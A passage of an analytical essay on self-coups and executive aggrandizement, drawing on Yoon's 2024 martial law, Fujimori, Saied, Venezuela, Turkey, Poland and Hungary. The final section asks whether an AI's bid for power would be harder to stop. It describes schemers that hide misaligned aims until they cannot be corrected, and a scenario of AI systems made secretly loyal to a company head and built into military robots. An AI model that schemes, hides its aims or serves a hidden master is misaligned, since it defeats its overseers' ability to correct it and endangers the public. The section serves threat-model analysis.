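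Yoon declared martial law in a television address at about 10:30 pm on 3 December. The martial law command then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. South Korea's parliament can't veto a declaration of martial law, but it can demand that the president cancel it (Michigan Public, 2025). That takes a majority of all 300 members, so the opposition had to get at least 151 into the chamber.

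Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung used a live YouTube broadcast to ask citizens to come to the Assembly, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Police closed the gates, let legislators through for a while and closed them again. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed a wall to get in. Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight and broke windows to enter the main building, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. At 1:02 am the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave soon afterwards, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 4:30 am.

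Asia Times reported that 18 of the 190 belonged to Yoon's own party. The opposition's 172 votes would have been enough without them.

Observers disagree about who deserves credit for stopping Yoon. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, emphasizes the swift and united resistance of opposition parties and civil society. But Yoon told troops to block the vote, and *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that only the military's self-restraint stopped him. Officers' testimony partly supports this. The head of the special forces said Yoon ordered him to have the doors broken down and the legislators dragged out, which he did not do. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the capital's defence command, said he told troops heading to the Assembly to wait at a bridge. In its later ruling on Yoon's removal, the Constitutional Court credited both the citizens who resisted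 and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because his party boycotted the vote. Lee and Yang (2024) warned in *South Korea shook a presidential power grab* that this failure could damage democracy. On 9 December the justice ministry banned Yoon from leaving the country. In a Gallup Korea poll that week, 75 percent wanted him impeached and 11 percent approved of his performance. On 14 December the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, four more than it needed.

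The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, and Lee won the election to replace him in June. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, though prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. Yoon appealed. The court sentenced his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years. In January another court had sentenced his prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 23 years for his part in the affair.

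### What soldiers expect other soldiers to do

Singh's *Seizing power* offers the best-known account of why some coups succeed and others fail. Drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, he argues that a coup is a coordination game in which each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as the rest of the army. He rejects the idea that coups resemble battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

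The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers on the ground struggle to tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Singh uses a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want different evenings out but would both rather go together than alone.

Suppose a colonel opposes a president's order to close parliament. She values the outcome at 3 if she and the army both refuse, at 2 if both obey, and at 0 if she ends up on the losing side. If she thinks the army will obey with probability *p*, obeying is worth 2*p* and refusing is worth 3(1 − *p*). She will obey whenever *p* is above 0.6, even though she thinks the order is wrong. A colonel who admires the president, with the 3 and the 2 swapped, will obey whenever *p* is above 0.4. The two officers act differently only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If both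 are 80 percent sure that the army will obey, both obey.

Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. High-ranking plotters succeed more often. The political science site Good Authority points out that Singh took much of this from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. Plotters can create common knowledge among officers with a single broadcast.

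Singh studied soldiers who tried to overthrow governments, but much of his theory extends to self-coups. A president already commands the army, so officers start out expecting each other to obey him, which may help explain why self-coups succeed more often than ordinary coups. Fujimori's soldiers occupied the newsrooms first, so nobody in the barracks could hear whether other units had refused. Saied's officers sat beside him as he spoke, which showed other officers where the high command stood.

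In Seoul, by contrast, the opposition got the Assembly to vote to cancel the orders that soldiers were carrying out. Television stations and the internet kept working, so the soldiers could watch the vote. Obeying their orders after that meant defying a lawful vote that the public had also seen.

But a self-coup also needs more active help from soldiers than an ordinary coup does. An ordinary coup can succeed if a few units seize the palace while most stay in their barracks. A president who wants to close a legislature needs soldiers to keep hundreds of politicians out, perhaps by force, and a unit that arrives late or stands around inside the building may defeat him without openly refusing. Some soldiers in Seoul may also have held back because they thought the order was wrong, regardless of what other units did. Singh's theory doesn't cover such soldiers, and testimony given after Yoon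 had lost can't show how many there were, because by then every witness had a reason to claim moral objections.

### How often self-coups succeed

The best-known success rate for self-coups, more than four in five for elected leaders, comes from Chin and Wright. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) found a much lower rate in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*. They recoded the Cline Center's coup data, identified 31 self-coups between 1951 and 2021, and sorted them by regime.

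| Regime when the self-coup began | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 21 | 18 |
| Presidential democracy | 7 | 2 |
| Parliamentary democracy | 2 | 2 |

Four successes out of nine in democracies is 44 percent, about half of Chin and Wright's rate. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a self-coup. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count only cases in which a president coerces another branch of government. Chin and Wright also count illegal attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections, which are more common and may be easier to get away with. With only nine cases, two more or two fewer successes would also move the 44 percent rate by more than 20 points.

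Nayib Bukele, who entered El Salvador's legislature with soldiers in 2020, is a problem for both counts. Pion-Berlin and colleagues define a failed attempt as one after which the president must give up power, but they class Bukele's as a failure even though he stayed in office. Chin and Wright wrote in 2024 that only one leader whose self-coup failed had stayed in office for more than a year, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic. In 2025 they called Bukele's attempt a failure too, which would make him the second. The percentages that the 2022 article gives for each type of regime also don't match a total of 31.

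Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that the military decides the outcome. In democracies, every president whose self-coup succeeded had military support, and every one who failed lacked it, except Bukele. The presidents of Indonesia in 2001 and Gambia in 2016 declared emergencies, but the armed forces refused to back them and both presidents lost office.

This correlation is strong, but the army's support may depend partly on how the attempt is going. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the entire Supreme Court. Congress voted to depose him a few weeks later, and only then did the army withdraw its support and escort him from the palace. If officers wait to see who is winning, their support may show little more than that the president looked likely to win. In Gambia, troops from neighbouring states helped force President Yahya Jammeh out, so his own army's refusal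 to back him does not fully explain his fall.

Gretchen Helmke, whose work Pion-Berlin and colleagues discuss, argues that presidents are most likely to attempt a self-coup when they lack a legislative majority and see no hope of a deal. Fujimori, Saied, Castillo and Yoon were all in roughly that position, so that position can't explain why their attempts ended differently.

### What voters would put up with

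Fujimori and Saied seem to have had most of the public behind them. Albertus and Grossman (2021), in *The Americas*, tested how readily voters support power grabs. In the summer of 2020 they surveyed about 4,400 people in each of Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and the United States, and asked them to imagine being citizens of another country. In one scenario, its president fires environmental officials or prosecutors who won't follow his political orders, and in the other, he adds loyal judges to a supreme court that has been blocking him.

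Eleven percent supported the firings, and 88 percent thought them inconsistent with democracy. Support for packing the court was about 12 percent in Argentina, 18 percent in Mexico, and 22 to 25 percent in Brazil and the United States. People who had voted for their own country's president were more favourable, although the survey did not state the fictional president's party. In Brazil and the United States, around 40 percent of these voters supported court packing, compared with 10 to 15 percent of other respondents.

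Albertus and Grossman randomly varied whether the president changed the law before firing the officials, ignored the law, or ignored an unwritten norm, and found that it made little difference. Among Americans who had voted for their president, support for purging the environmental agency was 6.7 points higher when he ignored a norm than when he ignored a law, but this was the largest such gap and was only borderline significant. These small differences count against the idea that voters will accept almost anything lawful and resist only when a leader breaks the law. The reason the president gave for packing the court hardly mattered either.

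Most people who disapproved still did not want the president impeached. On court packing, about 60 to 65 percent of respondents opposed impeachment, and Albertus and Grossman think most would rather leave the matter to the next election. Waiting helps a leader who is changing how elections work. Within days of Yoon's attempted self-coup in South Korea, three quarters of the public wanted him impeached. Sending troops into parliament may provoke people more than court packing does, but the countries also differ, and Yoon was already deeply unpopular. The experiment can't separate these explanations because none of its scenarios was a self-coup.

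For each act, the share of respondents who supported it was nearly equal to the share who called it democratic, so Albertus and Grossman infer that supporters did not see it as an attack on democracy. The similar percentages don't prove this, because the two groups may only partly overlap. Their conclusion also conflicts with Svolik's view that most people who tolerate violations of democracy recognize them as violations.

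The low support in the experiment is hard to reconcile with the Peruvian and Tunisian polls. Respondents judged an unnamed leader facing troubles they had not lived through, and Albertus and Grossman accept that years of one-sided messages might move real citizens further. They also cite the World Values Survey, in which the share of Mexicans who thought it good to have a strong leader who needn't bother with Congress and elections rose from 38 percent in 1996 to 69 percent in 2018. In Argentina it rose from 27 to 57 percent. Many people seem to like the idea of such a leader more than his actions, at least when the leader is unnamed.

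### Popularity, the army and the legislators

| Self-coup | Public opinion | Army and police | Legislators | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru 1992 | 71% approved, in the only poll published | Closed Congress and occupied newsrooms | Swore in a rival president | Won |
| Tunisia 2021 | 87% approved | Kept members out of parliament | Majority voted against him eight months later | Won |
| Peru 2022 | 44% approved | Rejected his action and arrested him | 101 of 130 removed him that afternoon | Lost |
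| South Korea 2024 | 75% wanted him impeached | Entered the Assembly but held back | 190 of 300 voted within three hours | Lost |

The two presidents with majority public support also had the army's support, and the other two had neither. Four cases are too few to show whether officers followed public opinion, whether presidents won the army's support separately, or whether popularity mattered.

Agreement among legislators was not enough without the capacity to enforce it. In Peru in 1992 they chose a new president, and in Tunisia more than half of them voted to end Saied's emergency, but neither act changed anything because soldiers obeyed the incumbent. Tunisia is also the best evidence that a self-coup can succeed because it is popular. If the poll was roughly right, most citizens didn't want parliament back, so there was little resistance to coordinate.

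South Korea offers the strongest evidence that coordination matters. When the legislators voted, soldiers were already in the building and the outcome was still open. Without a quorum, Yoon's decree would have stood until at least morning, giving officers more reason to think he would win. But the soldiers could probably have stopped the vote by force, so the legislators also depended on the soldiers' restraint.

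Peru's case in 2022 suggests that support from the army and other officials matters more than popularity. The president had 44 percent of the public on his side and might have found millions of defenders, but his ministers, generals and driver abandoned him before those supporters could organize. Popularity isn't always necessary either. Chin and Wright note that Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980 carried out successful self-coups in South Korea. Chun's soldiers killed large numbers of protesters in Gwangju. Both men were generals who already controlled the army, so Yoon's failure does not show that South Koreans could have defeated any president who tried.

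### What the presidents kept secret

All four presidents announced their self-coups but planned them in private. In Peru, officers had drafted plans for authoritarian rule before Fujimori took office, and preparations for the April 1992 self-coup may have taken two years. South Korean prosecutors alleged that Yoon had been preparing since before October 2023, but the trial court was not persuaded that his plan went back that far.

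Secrecy gives a president a few hours to move soldiers while his opponents are still at home. Those hours nearly decided the outcome in Seoul. If troops had occupied the National Assembly chamber before Yoon declared martial law, the lawmakers who climbed the walls to get in could not have formed a quorum.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the president to coordinate his own side. Officials he hasn't told can't prepare to help him, and when they hear the news they have to guess whether he will win. Chin and Wright find it very unusual that Yoon apparently acted without his own party leaders' support. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that some ministers learned of the declaration from television and that the police and army coordinated poorly. Officers who controlled the airspace over Seoul had not been told why special forces needed to fly there, and they delayed the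 helicopters for about forty minutes. Castillo kept his plan from almost everyone and had almost nobody with him when he announced it. Fujimori and Saied hid their plans from their opponents but secured the army's support first.

Even a leak may not help the president's opponents. In May 2021 the news site Middle East Eye published a memorandum, addressed to Saied's chief of staff, that proposed using Article 80 to concentrate power in the president's hands. Saied invoked the article two months later, and soldiers were at the gates of parliament before its speaker arrived.

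## When aggrandizement has been stopped, and what stopped it

Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey are the best-known cases of executive aggrandizement because their leaders succeeded for so long. To learn what stops a leader, one also has to study leaders who attacked the checks on their power and lost office anyway.

### How often it succeeds

Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, tried to find all aggrandizing leaders between 1989 and 2019. She counts an elected leader as aggrandizing only if he weakens horizontal and vertical constraints at about the same time, without suspending democratic institutions altogether. A president who only changes how judges are chosen may be experimenting with institutions, but one who also harasses journalists before an election is more likely to be trying to escape control.

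Laebens searched V-Dem's expert ratings for democracies where at least one of five ratings of courts and oversight and at least one of seven ratings of elections, media and civil society had fallen significantly within five years. She checked the 33 candidate episodes against Freedom House reports and other sources, dropped ten, and added three that the ratings had missed. Four of the resulting 26 were unresolved when she wrote, and the other 22 ended as follows.

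| How the episode ended | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The leader took over the political system | 6 | Hugo Chávez, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán |
| The leader lost an election | 6 | Donald Trump in 2020, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil |
| The leader left at a term limit | 5 | Álvaro Uribe in Colombia, Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines |
| The leader resigned or stepped aside | 3 | Rafael Correa in Ecuador, Jacob Zuma in South Africa |
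| Opponents forced the leader out | 2 | Evo Morales in Bolivia, Viktor Yanukovych in Ukraine |

By her count, democracy broke down in seven of the 22 cases (the six takeovers and Bolivia) and survived in the other 15. The attempts were also risky for the leaders, since ten of the 16 who had left office later faced legal charges.

One of the six takeovers has since ended. Laebens classed ten leaders as hegemonic, meaning they dominated the state so thoroughly that opponents could hardly hold them to account, and none of the ten had lost power at an election. Orbán lost power at an election in April 2026, after sixteen years in office.

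The results of a second study, *Democracy in Trouble* by Williamson, Akor and Edgell, are much gloomier. Using a V-Dem dataset that goes back to 1900, it found that democracy survived in only ten of 75 completed episodes of decline that began in democracies. Excluding coups, other sudden seizures of power and episodes shorter than three years left 33 cases of executive aggrandizement, and democracy survived in five.

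Democracy survived in about two thirds of Laebens's cases but only about 15 percent of those in Williamson and colleagues' study. The periods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how far a leader must go before each study counts the case. Williamson and colleagues include a case only if the country's score for electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.10. In eight of Laebens's 15 survivals, a related V-Dem score fell by less than that over the leader's whole tenure, or rose. Many of her survivals would therefore not have qualified for the other dataset.

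Both studies also miss leaders who were stopped at the start. Suppose 100 leaders try to escape the checks on their power. Fifty fail at the first step, because a court strikes down the decree or the leader's own party refuses to vote for it, and the experts' ratings barely move. Thirty of the other fifty succeed. A dataset built from the ratings would show a success rate of 60 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. Laebens acknowledges this bias and added three cases by hand because of it.

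The same bias distorts the evidence about what works. An attempt that a court ends in its first month almost never shows up in the data, while a recovery after eight years of decline is easy to see. Scandals, mass protests and lost elections will look like the main defences of democracy partly because they work late, once the damage is large enough to measure.

### Leaders who brought themselves down

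Williamson and colleagues compared each of their five cases of democratic survival with a breakdown that began at about the same time in a country with a similar democracy score.

| Democracy survived | How the leader lost power | Matched breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1971–1975 | Indira Gandhi called an election after almost 19 months of emergency rule and lost | Sri Lanka, 1970–1983 |
| Bulgaria, 2001–2018 | Boyko Borisov lost office after corruption scandals and protests | India, 2000–2017 |
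| Ecuador, 2007–2013 | Rafael Correa agreed not to run again, and his successor turned on him | Turkey, 2005–2013 |
| South Korea, 2008–2014 | The legislature impeached Park Geun-hye over corruption | Hungary, 2006–2018 |
| Slovenia, 2011–2021 | Janez Janša lost an election after corruption scandals | Hungary, 2006–2018 |

In all nine episodes, leaders attacked the media and civil society, and in every case except South Korea they also weakened the judiciary. The five who failed had damaged themselves through corruption or economic mismanagement, which the press exposed and people protested. They then overestimated their popularity. Williamson and colleagues call this pattern "resilience by mistake". Gandhi, for example, had jailed opponents and censored newspapers, and the censorship may have kept her from learning how unpopular she was. Leaders who destroyed democracy mostly avoided corruption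 and economic crises or survived them, often by blaming ethnic or religious minorities.

A mistake is easier to recognize as fatal once the leader has fallen. In June 2015 Erdoğan misjudged the voters, and his party lost its parliamentary majority. No coalition formed, fighting with Kurdish militants resumed, and his party won its majority back in a repeat election that November. Had he fallen, the June election might now count as his fatal mistake. The outcome of a mistake depends on whether anyone is still strong enough to exploit it. Park had only a slim majority in parliament and faced independent courts, while Orbán had two thirds of the seats and had chosen many of the judges.

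The new information that hurt these leaders was mostly about theft and incompetence. Voters who were tired of the scandals could reject Borisov without deciding whether he was an autocrat. An oversight body may therefore bring down an aggrandizing leader without persuading anyone that he is one. But voters who reject a leader over scandals may later take him back. Borisov and Janša both returned to office and resumed their attacks on democratic institutions, and two of the six leaders in Laebens's study who lost elections, Trump and the Czech Republic's Andrej Babiš, have since regained power.

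### The cost of raising the alarm too early

Opponents who see the danger early still have to choose how to respond. Cleary and Öztürk compared their choices in Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela. They call a response moderate if it aims to block a particular measure, for example by asking a court to strike down a decree, or to beat the leader at the next election. They call it radical if it aims to remove him sooner, even by lawful means such as asking a court to ban his party.

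Opponents in all five countries mostly stayed moderate during the leader's first term, when his aims were unclear and they expected to have a chance at the next election. After he won again, opponents in Venezuela, Turkey and Thailand turned to radical methods, and democracy broke down. Thailand's opposition boycotted the 2006 election to create a constitutional crisis, and the army then overthrew Thaksin Shinawatra. His allies won the next election, and after years of conflict the army took power again in 2014.

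In Turkey, the radical attempts to stop Erdoğan strengthened him. In 2008, less than a year after his party won 47 percent of the vote, the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to ban it for undermining secularism. The judges narrowly refused and cut its public funding instead. When rumours of a second case spread in 2010, the party quickly put forward the package of changes that gave it control over the courts. Cleary and Öztürk doubt that Erdoğan could have won over so many of the liberals who campaigned for the package if judges had not recently come close to banning the elected governing party. The coup attempt of July 2016 helped him even more. His approval rating rose to 68 percent, and he called the coup "a gift from God".

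Correa's opponents in Ecuador behaved differently. In 2015 they held large protests against a plan to abolish presidential term limits. When part of a crowd chanted for Correa to go, Jaime Nebot, the mayor of Guayaquil and a leader of the protests, answered that they would have to remove him at the ballot box. Correa found it hard to portray them as coup plotters. The economy was doing badly by then, and he decided not to run in 2017. His chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, broke with him, and the country restored term limits in 2018.

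Opponents who act on an alarm can therefore do harm if they are wrong about the leader. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that he wants unchecked power. If they use only moderate methods, a leader who wants it will get it 90 percent of the time and one who doesn't never will, so the risk to democracy is 27 percent. If they try to remove him, they succeed 50 percent of the time, but democracy still collapses in 40 percent of those cases because they broke its rules. A leader who survives the attempt ends up with unchecked power 80 percent of the time, whatever he first intended, because he now has a reason to purge his enemies and the public will let him. The total risk is 60 percent, more than twice as high. Removal is safer only if they are more than two thirds sure that he wants unchecked power.

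Resistance weakens with every step the leader takes, so waiting is dangerous, but drastic resistance can backfire. Opponents can reduce both risks by resisting early with methods that do little damage if they have misjudged him. A lawsuit against a decree does little harm if the leader turns out to be honest. A failed coup can turn an honest leader into an autocrat, and it gives a dishonest one an excuse to take more power.

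Five cases can't settle whether radical opposition tactics cause democratic breakdown. Opponents may turn radical because a leader has already become more dangerous, in which case their tactics would accompany breakdown without causing it. Officers linked to Fethullah Gülen, rather than Erdoğan's main opponents, attempted the 2016 coup, and the secular parties suffered for it even though they had resisted it. Bolivia also recovered faster than the theory implies. After protests and pressure from the army forced Morales out in 2019, Cleary and Öztürk thought a return to democratic institutions in late 2020 unlikely. Bolivia held an election in October 2020, and Morales's party won and took office.

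### Venezuela since July 2024

In Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, the opposition united behind a retired diplomat, Edmundo González, because the authorities had barred its most popular leader, María Corina Machado, from running. The voting machines print a tally sheet at each polling table, and the parties' witnesses can take a copy. The opposition had trained volunteers to collect these copies. The electoral council declared that Nicolás Maduro had won with 51 percent, but it did not publish the results from each table. The opposition then put copies of more than four fifths of the sheets online, which showed about 67 percent for González and about 30 percent for Maduro.

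Any Venezuelan with an internet connection could look up the result from their own polling table and know that millions of others could do the same. Few stolen elections have been so well documented. People protested within a day, including in poor districts that had once supported Chávez. But the army and the courts stayed with Maduro. Security forces arrested around 2,000 people, and about two dozen died in the unrest. The Supreme Court confirmed the official result in August, González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. Detection and interpretation had both succeeded, and the opposition had coordinated unusually well, but it lacked the capacity to remove a government that the army still supported.

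On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured Maduro, whom voters had been unable to remove. Power passed to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, rather than to González. The Supreme Court ordered her to take over two days after his capture, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). She governs with Washington's approval and under heavy pressure from it, as the Argentine newspaper La Nación reports in *Machado y Delcy Rodríguez se disputan el protagonismo en Venezuela* (2026).

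Rodríguez's government and part of the opposition have been negotiating since August. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that the plan under discussion would hold regional elections before the presidential one, an order that Machado rejects. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) describes the American plan, which is to renew the Supreme Court and then the electoral council. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, starting a six-month period for calling an election. The existing National Assembly, led by Rodríguez's brother, has to approve the 32 new judges.

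On 3 December 2026, Venezuela still had no election date. Machado had returned in October after ten months abroad and could move around freely. In The Rio Times' *Machado Says Venezuela Could Vote in July* (2026), she said a vote in July 2027 was technically possible but the authorities still held more than 400 political prisoners. Henrique Capriles, the opposition's candidate against Chávez in 2012, credits President Trump rather than voters with Maduro's removal, according to The Rio Times' *Capriles Backs Machado, Faults Assembly* (2026). The tally sheets may still matter, because any government that holds an honest election will be judged against them. But for seventeen months they did not force Maduro from office, and his removal left most of his officials in place.

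### Turkey since March 2025

Ekrem İmamoğlu won Istanbul's mayoral election in March 2019 by about 13,000 votes, but Turkey's electoral board annulled the result. This obvious abuse of power backfired, and he won the repeat election that June by about 800,000 votes. By early 2025 he was the main opposition party's likely candidate for president.

On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University annulled the degree of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the city's mayor. Turkish presidents must have a university degree. Police detained him the next morning, and on 23 March a court jailed him pending trial on corruption charges, which he denies. His party held its presidential primary that day, opened it to non-members, and said about 15 million people voted. Crowds gathered outside Istanbul's city hall night after night, in the largest protests since those over Gezi Park in 2013, and police detained nearly 2,000 people.

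The protesters did not free İmamoğlu, but they may have saved his party's control of the city. Erdoğan's government had often replaced jailed mayors in Kurdish towns with its own appointees. In Istanbul, it let the city council elect an acting mayor from İmamoğlu's party. The protests may not have been the reason, since the court had jailed him on corruption charges rather than the terrorism charge that usually leads to such a replacement.

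Erdoğan also accepted a heavy economic cost. The lira fell sharply on the day of the arrest, and the central bank sold tens of billions of dollars to support it. İmamoğlu stayed in jail for the rest of the year while police arrested other mayors from his party. In November, prosecutors filed charges that could bring him more than 2,000 years in prison.

Angry citizens had a safer way to act together in the 2019 episode than in the 2025 one. In 2019 the government itself gave them a second vote within three months, so they could respond by secret ballot. In 2025 the next presidential election was three years away, so those who objected had to go into the streets. Their numbers were visible there, but the police could arrest them, and there was no agreed threshold for how many protesters would be enough.

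### Poland, October 2023

Law and Justice had governed Poland for eight years when it faced voters on 15 October 2023. It came first with 35 percent of the vote, down from almost 44 percent four years earlier, and won 194 of the 460 seats in the lower house. Three opposition groups together won 54 percent of the vote and 248 seats. Turnout was 74 percent, the highest in any Polish parliamentary election since the end of communism. Donald Tusk became prime minister in December.

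The three groups ran separately for Poland's lower house but had made clear that they would govern together. For the upper house, where each district elects one member, they agreed not to run against each other and won about two thirds of the seats. The lower house uses proportional representation, so a divided opposition could win a majority there without uniting behind one leader. Kaczyński never had the two-thirds majority that let Orbán rewrite Hungary's constitution.

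Voters learned little new about the courts in 2023, because the dispute over them had been public since 2015. But the Law and Justice government had given many people reasons of their own to object. In 2020 the Constitutional Tribunal it controlled had almost completely banned abortion, which brought huge crowds into the streets. Inflation passed 18 percent in February 2023. That May the government passed a law creating a commission that could have barred Tusk from public office, and several hundred thousand people marched in Warsaw a few days later. Voters could also still get the information they needed, because the main independent television company had survived an attempt to force its American owner to sell.

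Joint action at the ballot box was therefore decisive, helped by economic trouble and the government's own overreach. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributed, because vote counts don't separate voters angry about food prices from those angry about judges.

### Hungary, April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, and Viktor Orbán's Fidesz won 52, according to Czech public television in *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*. Orbán had tilted elections in his favour for years, but officials still counted the votes and published a result that removed him.

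Uniting the opposition had not been enough in 2022, when six parties, ranging from the left to a formerly far-right party, ran a joint list and lost to Fidesz by about 20 points. In 2026 Orbán's opponents instead gathered behind a single new party, and some smaller parties chose not to run. Under Orbán's electoral rules, most seats (106) go to whichever candidate comes first in a district. This had helped Fidesz while its opponents were divided, but once another party was clearly ahead, the same rules gave that party a supermajority.

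Magyar's rise began with new information about a pardon, not the constitution. In February 2024 a Hungarian news site revealed that President Katalin Novák, an Orbán ally, had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, as did Judit Varga, Magyar's former wife and the former justice minister who had approved the pardon. Magyar, until then a little-known member of the Fidesz establishment, publicly denounced its corruption. The Irish Times' *The dismantling of Viktor Orban's Hungary* (2026) notes that he built Tisza into a formidable force in barely two years.

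The economy was also stagnant and badly needed the EU money still frozen, according to the Czech news site Lidovky.cz in *Maďarsko po Orbánovi mění kurz. Premiér Magyar prosazuje reformy nebývalým tempem*. The article adds that in his first months Magyar, like Orbán, opposed the EU's common migration policy and left Orbán's laws against LGBT people in force. *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reports that parliament softened one of these laws only in October and that human rights advocates still saw serious gaps.

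Former Fidesz voters' move to Magyar's party fits Svolik's argument that voters will punish an undemocratic leader if they can do so without giving up policies they like. It doesn't prove the argument, because the result would look much the same if those voters had tired of a poor economy and a corrupt government. Either way, they did not need anyone to tell them that Orbán had weakened the courts. The leader's scandal and the economy gave them reasons to leave, and Magyar gave them a single party to join.

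### How much the winners could undo

Tusk's coalition won Poland's election but lacked the power to reverse much of what Law and Justice had done. It had 248 seats, and overriding a presidential veto takes three fifths of the members voting, or 276 if all vote. President Duda blocked its plans for the courts until his term ended in 2025, and voters narrowly elected a successor whom Law and Justice also supported. More than two thousand judges kept their posts although they had been appointed through a council that the old government had put under political control.

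Tusk's government did better where it needed no new law. Within a week of taking office, it used its powers as owner to replace the managers of public television, a method that even some critics of Law and Justice found legally doubtful. In February 2024, the European Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to 137 billion euros in EU funds, based largely on the government's plans.

The Venice Commission warned in 2011 that Hungary's cardinal laws could constrain a later majority. Magyar avoided this only because he won two thirds of the seats himself. XYZ's *Prof. Bogdan Góralczyk* (2026), an article on a Polish news site, points out that Magyar can therefore change the system more easily than Poland's government can. Within weeks parliament passed an anti-corruption law and voted to close an office that Orbán had used against his critics. In July it amended the constitution to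 remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, and the main public channels stopped broadcasting news pending an overhaul. ČT24 reports that the government also dissolved 16 foundations, which it says returned assets worth 1.28 trillion forints to the state.

Some of Orbán's system collapsed without any new law. Several private media companies closed or dismissed staff once state advertising dried up. Their owners, businessmen close to Fidesz, had supported Orbán while they expected him to stay in power, and Lidovky.cz quotes an analyst who says they no longer want to invest because he is so weak.

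Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, judges that despite "occasional stumbles" the government is working with conviction to rebuild democracy. Hanson (2026), in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, finds broad public support but reports that analysts warn of a backlash. Hungarians now have to judge the intentions of Orbán's successor. Magyar, who has two thirds of the seats, is rapidly amending the constitution and replacing the officials Orbán chose. Both a sincere democrat and someone who wanted the same powers for himself would have to do much of this.

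Amnesty International called the plan to dismiss the president unacceptable, and Fidesz accused Magyar of building an autocratic regime. Márta Pardavi, co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, agreed that some of the changes were urgent. But she questioned the haste behind others, especially a plan to limit members of parliament to twelve years in office, which would stop many opposition legislators from running again in 2030.

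## Would an AI's bid for power be harder to stop because it is hidden?

Péter Magyar's opponents have to guess his aims, but they can watch him amend the constitution. Many people who study AI expect to face a misaligned AI that hides its acts as well as its aims. They argue that it would therefore be harder to stop than a leader like Orbán, and that the most urgent task is to find out what AI systems are really doing. This argument depends on three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

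Some researchers argue that a misaligned AI would hide its aims until nobody could stop it. Developers can retrain or delete a system whose aims they dislike, so a misaligned system would do better to behave well while it was weak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this in 2014 as a "treacherous turn", and researchers now call an AI that behaves this way a schemer. They disagree about how likely scheming is. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, estimated in 2023 that ordinary training methods had about a one in four chance of producing a schemer, if the system pursued goals and was sophisticated enough to scheme.

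The argument also requires human power-seekers to be worse at hiding than an AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that building a military force today is almost impossible to keep secret because it takes many people a long time. Others would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national one.

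Finally, the argument requires that power grabs be hard to stop because they are hidden. Writers seldom defend this claim separately. They tend to assume that a plot will be stopped once it is noticed, as Forethought does with the private army. The assumption is reasonable there, because a state that knows where a few hundred gunmen are can usually disarm them. Forethought does not extend it to every power grab, and much of its report concerns leaders who would have no need to hide.

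### What people can hide

Human power-seekers hide their aims very well, and may be better at it than AI systems. Orbán did not campaign on a new constitution, and a closet autocrat is dangerous because he proposes the same reforms as a sincere reformer. Developers can do something like copying an AI system, putting the copies in a thousand imaginary situations and counting how many ignore an election result, which nobody can do with a politician.

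Leaders who try to seize power have trouble hiding their acts because they need help. Orbán needed 258 votes in parliament to rewrite the constitution, and Fujimori needed soldiers in the newsrooms. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says such leaders usually cannot seize power brazenly because they must offer supporters an ideology and a plausible justification for each move. A president who keeps his plan from his own side, as Castillo and Yoon did, may find nobody ready to help him.

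An AI would escape this limit if copies of it could do all the work, but so would a person who controlled enough AI labour. Forethought describes one way this could happen, which it calls secret loyalty. An AI system appears to serve an institution while it works for someone else.

The head of a leading AI company might begin by replacing his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the next. Eventually an army buys robots that the company's systems designed. The robots pass the army's tests but will act when he orders them to.

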